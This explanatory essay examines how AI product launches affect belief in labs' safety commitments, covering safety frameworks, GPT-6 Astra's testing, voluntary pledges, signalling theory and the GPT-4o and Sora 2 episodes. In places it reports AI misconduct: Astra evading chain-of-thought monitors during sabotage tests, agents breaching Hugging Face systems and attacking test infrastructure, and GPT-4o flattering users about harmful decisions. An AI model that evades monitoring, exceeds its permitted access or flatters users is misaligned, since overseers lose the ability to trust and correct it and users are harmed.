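# How consumer product launches shape public belief in AI companies' safety commitments

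## What AI companies have promised about safety

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three sell their models to the public and have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will limit the risks of what they build. The most serious promises concern catastrophic risks, mainly biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

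Most people never read AI companies' safety promises, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. One argument is that these people judge the promises by the products. They see what a company releases, how soon and with which protections, and infer how much risk it accepts. On this view, if they conclude that it accepts a lot, they stop believing what it says about safety, and later attempts to agree on rules for AI suffer. Whether this is right depends first on what the companies promised and how much of it outsiders could check.

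### A safety framework, step by step

AI companies make most of their promises about catastrophic risk in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company went through every step in public within a month.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three AI abilities: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, an ability must create a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with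 the tools of 2021. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice therefore falls outside the framework, and OpenAI handles such harms under other policies.

Each tracked ability has thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

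OpenAI then runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets in advance, and human experts do slower tests where it needs more evidence. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get from it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It published fuller evidence on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and used two zero-days while working on it. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections, and on the operating system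 it found a way to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

Each threshold determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. At High, safeguards must be in place before release. At Critical, OpenAI must also protect the model during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It had a new reason for caution because its agents had recently compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. (An AI agent is a system that acts for a user, for example by browsing or running software.) The safeguards had to cover both criminals using Astra and Astra acting on its own. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out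 of its limits, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted the models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

The framework has no public figure for how much risk may remain, so 91.5% can't be checked against a published threshold. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges when they do. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, more testing or tighter conditions. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI released Astra with limits on September 3. A restricted set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome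 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

An escape clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

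### The three main frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025 and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again. Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025. Its thresholds are called "critical capability levels", and the abilities it covers include harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI handles outside its framework.

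Anthropic revises its safety commitments most often. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of versions, and the latest, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone.

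For any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones. These include filters on what the model reads and writes, controls on who gets exemptions from those filters, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The broader, industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that its model does not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation too, but does not guarantee it.

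A particular model's test results appear in its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with the model. Google calls its version a model card. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. Under the framework, these findings include what the company tested, the results for each tracked ability, and its reasons for releasing the model.

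System cards can include results that reflect poorly on the product. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, for signs of misconduct. The summary of Astra's card, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to during sabotage tasks. On September 29, after the launch, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A company can therefore cover a new product by adding a few pages to an older report, and a reader who looks for a separate card may not find one.

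Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each launch. The report covers all the models the company has released, and in it Anthropic must explain why their benefits justify their risks.

### Joint pledges and how companies kept them

Labs have also made promises together. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to guard their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The remaining commitments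 covered rewards for reporting flaws, labels for AI-made audio and images, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only evidence that a company had published about itself by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

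OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies did best on their promise to label AI-made audio and images, averaging 92%. That figure overstates how well they did, because half of them made no models that produce audio or images, and many of those got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the average cannot be that high with eleven zeros and no full marks.) Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps with marketing, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology and its limits.

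A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study is therefore a good measure of what companies were willing to document, but a weaker measure of how they behaved.

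The next joint pledge came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that point. For the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments that relied on its existing framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025.

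In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. A common failing, also visible in Astra's case, was that companies did not quantify the risk they would accept. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its grade applies to an earlier version.

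A company can do well on either exercise and still break a promise under commercial pressure. The argument about product launches concerns credibility, meaning how likely an observer thinks a company is to keep a promise when doing so is expensive. A rubric for published documents cannot determine that.

### What has become law

California law now requires some of these commitments. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and let employees report safety concerns. A company that breaks these rules, or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for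 a frontier lab, though a public finding that it had misled people might do it more harm.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the makers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to keep a safety framework, assess severe risks before release and report serious incidents. Much of the resulting paperwork goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public.

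In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework remains in use, may define catastrophic risk differently, and covers some practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. These laws therefore did not simply turn the existing frameworks into legal duties, and regulators may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the better-known framework.

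### What an outsider can see

Anyone can see a lab's products, their prices, their release dates and what they refuse to do. People can also read its safety frameworks, system cards and legally required reports, though this takes more patience. The company keeps private its full test results and most of its internal arguments about whether to release a product. OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Its framework lets employees request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise to tell the public when its leadership overrules the group.

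Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of its staff and to mark each redaction in the public version. Its policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. Outsiders often learn of small lapses from the company itself. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but no one outside the company had the material to check that judgment.

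OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes agreements under which four outside organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within. The public, however, still depends on what those assessors are free to publish.

ChatGPT users can notice some of these safety measures without reading about them. Astra's monitor may pause a task and ask the user to review an action before it continues, and OpenAI warned before the launch that such checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Users can't tell from these interruptions how well the monitor would work against a determined attacker.

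## How a launch can count as evidence about a promise

People who can't inspect a frontier lab's tests have to judge its promises by its public actions, and a product launch is often the most conspicuous of these. The launch gives them an impression of how much risk the company accepts (its visible risk tolerance). Concluding from this that the company won't keep its safety promises requires a further inference, and how sound that inference is depends on what kind of belief the launch is supposed to change.

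### Trust, credibility and reputation

Credibility is the degree to which people believe a company will keep a particular promise, even if that means giving something up. Trust is the willingness to rely on a company without being able to check what it does. Reputation is the shared opinion of a company based on its past conduct, and someone can know it without having dealt with the company.

Trust in a company, belief in its promises and reliance on its products often exist without one another. A promise can be credible even if nobody trusts the company, for instance because a regulator would catch a breach and punish it heavily. And people rely on ChatGPT for recipes and homework every day without any view on whether OpenAI would stop developing a dangerous model.

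The standard account of why people trust an organisation comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot monitor or control. They based it on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is sticking to principles that person finds acceptable, including keeping one's word.

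A promise to hold back a dangerous model requires ability, benevolence and integrity. The lab must be able to detect the danger, care about people who may never be its customers, and keep its word while a rival is selling something similar. A product that works well shows that the lab can build software, but Mayer and his co-authors treated ability as specific to a field, and skill at making a chatbot pleasant to use does not carry over to testing for biological weapons risk. A hasty launch bears more on benevolence and integrity. The same release can make people trust a company more in one respect and less in another, and someone who says after a launch that they trust OpenAI more may only mean that the product is good.

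### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) begins with a simple game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends one of two messages to a second player, who can't see it. Both players get a reward if the second one correctly guesses how the coin landed. The messages mean nothing at first, but as the players learn which guesses succeed, they settle on a shared code. The code works even though the sender gives up nothing by sending either message, because both players want the receiver to be right.

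A careless company wants people to think it careful, so it has reason to make the same safety promises as a careful one. Feedback on these promises is also scarce. Users find out within minutes whether a chatbot answers well, but they may never find out whether its maker would have withheld a dangerous model, because the occasion may not arise or may stay secret. Rosenstock concludes that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements behave better than the ones that don't. Companies also can't choose which of their acts others will read as signals, since "every visible output and action they make is a candidate signal". On this account, people are entitled to treat a launch as evidence even if the company didn't intend it as a signal, though they can easily misread it.

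A sender can make words more believable by attaching a price to them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, applied this idea, familiar from the study of deterrence between states, to AI. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, and defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They described four ways to send one:

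- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish a breach, such as a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. It costs little as long as the sender keeps its word.
- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start. Examples are licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, or heavy investment in facilities for testing models. The sender can't get the money back.
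- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, depending on what it does next. One example is investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose workings people can understand.

The safety frameworks that labs publish are mostly attempts at tying hands, so they depend on an audience that notices when a company breaks its word and punishes it. Few people read the frameworks, which weakens that threat. Spending money on safety has a different weakness as a signal, because it separates careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones would refuse to spend the same amount. KTVU's *Live updates* on a trial in May 2026 put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, and a company worth that much could pay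 for a large testing laboratory whether or not it intended to act on the results.

Rosenstock also points out that a company can easily signal caution without changing its behaviour, while signals that require real sacrifice may keep it from competing successfully. The companies that sacrifice the most to prove they are careful might fall behind, and their restraint would then matter less.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude

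*Decoding Intentions*, the best-known attempt to read launches in this way, compares two occasions on which a lab went beyond public statements: OpenAI's publication of a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described dangers that it and outside testers had found in the model, gave examples of harmful answers from an early version, and explained what it had done to reduce the dangers. Publishing this kind of material gives a company's critics something to quote. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received the card well. But Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

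OpenAI intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which was weaker than GPT-4 and already used by many of OpenAI's customers, and the authors presumed that this was why OpenAI had not felt a need for such detailed safety testing. Enormous numbers of people then began using ChatGPT. Rival companies, afraid of being left behind, looked for ways to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a fast-track "green lane" for releasing products. OpenAI had warned against a race to the bottom on safety, but its product helped set off something very like one. The authors added that OpenAI was facing criticism over copyright, the working conditions of people who labelled its data, and how easily users got round the models' safety controls. They concluded more generally that actions a company takes for other reasons can drown out the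 ones meant to show its intentions.

This is a judgement about how people understood events, not a measurement of what they believed. It also combines two separate complaints. The first is that ChatGPT made Google hurry, which is a fact about the launch's consequences. The second is that OpenAI accepted much risk in releasing ChatGPT. The authors' own account suggests that it did not, since the underlying model was already in circulation.

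OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between finishing its training and releasing it. OpenAI was therefore still holding back the stronger model while ChatGPT was becoming popular. Anyone who concluded from ChatGPT's launch that the company would also rush out its most capable model would have been wrong about GPT-4, at least on timing.

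Later reporting makes the ChatGPT launch look more hurried than *Decoding Intentions* implied. In June 2026 Daily Sabah carried a Reuters story in which four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. According to the story, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to build a competing product at once. One of the four recalled the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

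The two accounts are compatible, because a company can rush out a product to beat a rival and still expect little public interest in it. But the sources were anonymous and spoke more than three years afterwards. In November 2022 hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the two weeks, and the public saw a free and rather impressive chatbot. Much of the evidence about whether a launch was rushed comes out only years later.

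Anthropic's delay in launching Claude has been judged more favorably. Anthropic trained a first version in early 2022 and later said it had held it back to do safety research. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it would not get back. They thought Anthropic did so to encourage better industry norms, and that it showed a willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke.

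The delay set Anthropic back, and Reuters estimated that it then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. But the delay was a seriously flawed signal of Anthropic's commitment to safety. Anthropic hadn't announced the product, so most people could learn of its restraint only afterward and from Anthropic itself. The one competitor that did hear about the project saw it as a threat and sped up. A delay can also have other causes, such as an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power, and outsiders would struggle to tell a young company with both problems from one holding back on principle.

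Restraint can also create expectations that a company never agreed to meet. A critic whose post is summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, charged that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as being at the frontier. If this was only ever an impression, Anthropic had not tied its hands, and it could change course without breaking any written promise. People who had relied on the impression felt misled all the same. (Anthropic has held models back since. *The Deferral Trap* describes a 244-page system card that it published in April 2026 for a model it did not offer to the public.)

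### The report in OpenAI's boardroom

*Decoding Intentions* compared OpenAI unfavourably with its closest rival, although the report's third author, Helen Toner, sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

The New York Times described what followed in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). Altman met Toner and complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI. Altman was not persuaded and said that "any amount of criticism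 from a board member carries a lot of weight."

Signalling theory applies to that remark too. A director normally has good reason to protect the company, so readers pay more attention when one criticises it than when a competitor says the same thing.

Toner gave a harsher account in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman started lying to other directors after the paper came out, to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays similar reporting by The New Yorker that directors compared notes and realised Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board fired him in November 2023, but staff threatened to leave en masse, he was back within five days,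 and Toner lost her seat.

The paper's part in this is easy to overstate. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2023) described it as "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" and thought it was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board. Toner said that the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman when the quarrel over the paper began. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for The Verge, reported her testimony that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act, led to the dismissal. After reading the testimony of Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the dismissal, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) concluded in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the affair had been primarily about lying and management. The law firm WilmerHale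 reviewed the dismissal and found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But the jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

Toner said that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and she told the court that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not being well informed. The launch gave users evidence that OpenAI could build a remarkable product, but it also gave a director evidence that management did not consult the people whose job was to oversee it, which bears on management's integrity. The wider public could infer this only once Toner spoke about it, a year and a half after the launch.

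### How far one launch should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a launch should change an observer's belief about a lab's safety promise. Suppose the observer thinks the lab is equally likely to be a "keeper", which would keep its promise when that became expensive, or a "breaker", which would not. Suppose also that keepers rush a given launch 40% of the time and breakers 80% of the time. The observer then sees the lab rush a launch.

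It helps to picture 200 labs, 100 of each type. Among them 40 keepers and 80 breakers rush, which makes 120 rushed launches, and 40 out of 120 is a third. In symbols:

P(keeper | rush) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The probability that the lab is a keeper has fallen from 50% to 33%. Now suppose that competition is so fierce that keepers rush 70% of the time, while breakers still do so 80% of the time. Keepers then account for 70 of the 150 rushed launches, and the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. The observer learns very little from the launch, even if it looks just as reckless as before, because keepers rush almost as often as breakers.

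A lab that does not rush a launch is more likely to be a keeper. With rates of 40% and 80%, the probability is 75%. With rates of 70% and 80%, it is 60%. So in the competitive case, where most labs rush, observers learn more from an unhurried launch, which raises the estimate by 10 points, than from a rushed one, which lowers it by about 3.

What an observer should believe after a launch also depends on what they believed before it. With the 40% and 80% figures, an observer who was 90% sure that the lab was a keeper should drop to 82%, and one who gave it a 10% chance should drop to 5%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same launch and still disagree widely, which may be one reason why arguments about launches rarely end in agreement.

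Several rushed launches are stronger evidence than one. If each launch were independent evidence, three would take the observer from 50% to 11% in the first case and to 40% in the competitive one. The actual shift is smaller because the same executives face the same rivals each time, so the second and third launches add less new evidence.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and the numbers here are only illustrative, but the events of 2022 give some idea of which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic had a working chatbot that year and did not release it, so not every lab would have rushed. After ChatGPT took off, Google looked for shortcuts too, which suggests that pressure was pushing careful and careless companies towards the same behaviour. If that is right, a rushed launch was better evidence about a company's character before the race began than it has been since. But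 two or three companies are very little evidence for this, and Anthropic gave up less by holding back in early 2022 than it would have a year later.

The division into two types is also too simple, since a company might keep its word under moderate pressure and break it under more. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, argued in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Anyone who accepts this should doubt every company's safety promises from the start, and will therefore learn little from a particular launch.

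### When early release is the careful course

OpenAI has long answered charges of haste by describing its approach as iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and in steps so that the company and society can learn from their use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the best way to handle the difficulties of deployment was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and to regulate it. *Our approach to AI safety* added that OpenAI could not predict every way people would use or abuse its systems, so "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making them safer.

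In terms of the worked example, OpenAI is disputing the first number, the share of keepers that launch early. If careful companies believe in releasing early, they may do it more often than careless ones. If 60% of keepers and 50% of breakers launched early, an early launch would raise the probability that a company is a keeper from 50% to 55%. An observer therefore has to decide whether the case for iterative deployment is sound before drawing any conclusion from an early launch.

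The case is good where mistakes are small and the company can repair them. If a chatbot invents facts or users get around its rules, the company sees the failure, changes the system and learns from it. Internal testers would not have thought of everything that millions of people try. It also helps if the company runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because it can then change or withdraw the product for everyone at once. A company that publishes a model's weights for download can't do that.

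The same reasoning fails for the harms that safety frameworks exist to prevent. No company can learn about mass-casualty attacks by letting them happen and then issuing a fix. At most, early release can reveal warning signs in weaker models, such as what criminals ask for and which safeguards they defeat. These signs are useful only if stronger models fail in similar ways and the company leaves itself time between releases to act on them.

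Early release also affects competitors. The case for iterative deployment rests on what OpenAI and its users can learn, but a launch could teach them a lot and still make everyone less safe by pushing other companies to cut their reviews short. In his 2023 essay, Altman listed accelerating an unsafe race among the downsides that could lead OpenAI to change its plans for continuous deployment, though he did not specify at what point this would happen. By September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

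However, without ChatGPT, the world might have met more powerful systems later and with less warning. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies less than eight months after the launch. Governments seem unlikely to have moved so quickly on a technology that few voters had tried. If so, the launch that did most to undermine OpenAI's reputation for caution also helped start the cooperation on rules that the company's critics wanted, though there is no way to test this.

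By these conditions, the ChatGPT launch does fairly well on the risk from the product itself, because the model was already in use, OpenAI could change it at any time, and most of the harms it could do were repairable. It does badly on its effect on rivals, although even OpenAI did not foresee how large that effect would be. But if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI chose the date to get ahead of Anthropic, and whatever it learned from the public was a by-product. A sound policy can justify a launch made for other reasons, but such a launch is poor evidence that the company is following the policy.

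A launch is better evidence when learning from use and beating competitors call for different decisions, such as when early use reveals a serious problem just as a competitor is about to release. A company that practises iterative deployment should then slow down, while one that only claims to would carry on. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can easily verify a launch date, but to tell the two kinds of company apart, they would also need to know what the company had found before it chose that date and whether the finding changed its plans.

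## What careless consumer products say about promises on catastrophe

Most of the launches that have embarrassed AI companies had little to do with catastrophic risk. People complained that a chatbot flattered its users or harmed teenagers, or that a video app made deepfakes (realistic fake footage) of real people. OpenAI's safety framework does not cover such harms. People who conclude from these launches that OpenAI would also be careless with a model that could help build biological weapons are judging its conduct in one area by its conduct in another.

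That is reasonable if the same things drive both. Critics seldom set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

- The same leaders decide whether to release a video app and whether to release a dangerous model.
- The same launch dates squeeze the tests for everyday harms and the tests for catastrophic ones.
- The same competitors push the company to hurry in both cases.
- So a company that is careless about everyday harms is probably careless about catastrophic ones too.

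The last line doesn't strictly follow, because a company with one set of leaders, one calendar and one group of rivals could still guard some things much better than others.

OpenAI has also changed which harms it treats as catastrophic. The newsletter Obsolete noted that the first version of the Preparedness Framework covered persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked risks in April 2025, ten days before it released a ChatGPT update that became notorious for flattery. The old persuasion tests would probably have missed the problem, since they measured whether a model could change people's opinions.

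### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised almost anything they told it, including bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on May 2.

By its own account, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it chose to release the update. It later traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal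 that limited flattery. It called the release a mistake and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

OpenAI noticed the failure, reversed it within days and published an unflattering account of it, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. Its decision before the launch is more worrying, because it trusted metrics over expert doubts. Decisions about catastrophic risk also depend on expert judgement where automated tests are inconclusive, and a company that habitually favours metrics over that judgement could miss a danger it had no test for.

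*OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) describes seven lawsuits that families and users filed in November 2025 over suicides and delusions. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI knowingly released the original GPT-4o too early in 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If they are right, the 2025 update repeated a problem OpenAI already knew about.

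### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video model, on September 30, 2025, with an app for making short videos and scrolling through other people's. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published that day, listed extensive safeguards. Every video carried a visible watermark and hidden data about its origin. The app was supposed to use a person's likeness only with consent, and OpenAI said it took measures to block other depictions of public figures. Filters checked the request and the finished video for sexual material, terrorist propaganda and encouragement of self-harm. The app limited continuous scrolling for teenagers and prevented adults from starting conversations with them.

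Several of these protections failed almost at once. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, listed the failures in a November 10 letter to Altman, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025). Researchers had got past the protections against impersonation within 24 hours of the launch, and free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tried to make news-style videos of 20 known false claims and succeeded with 16. Users had made deepfakes of dead celebrities and of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not consented. OpenAI had also left it to copyright holders to opt out, and clips of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking meth had spread.

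OpenAI announced its first big changes within days of the release. It reached an agreement with Martin Luther King Jr.'s family on October 16 and another with Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies on October 20. "That's all well and good if you're famous," J.B. Branch, who wrote Public Citizen's letter, told Ortutay and O'Brien. Branch thought OpenAI could have settled many of the issues before the release because they were design choices. Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw the product, but OpenAI kept Sora open until April 26, 2026. The company's notice on the launch page gives no reason for the closure, so critics can't count it as a concession.

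Public Citizen went further than the evidence when it took the ease of getting round the safeguards as a sign that OpenAI was pursuing "few, if any, effective redlines". A company can work hard on a watermark and still see someone remove it. But OpenAI chose its opt-out rule for copyright, and it chose to release the app before reaching terms with the people users were most likely to impersonate. Those choices are better evidence than the failed filters of how willing OpenAI is to give something up for other people's sake. The filters are more relevant to its ability to prevent harm, since it also relies on filters to keep ChatGPT from helping with weapons, although it can put far more effort into those.

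### The lawsuits by eight states

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), published by the Associated Press the next day, reported that the states sued under consumer protection laws. Iowa accused OpenAI of letting ChatGPT give dangerous medical advice, encourage paranoia and coach people to hurt others or kill themselves. The states argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

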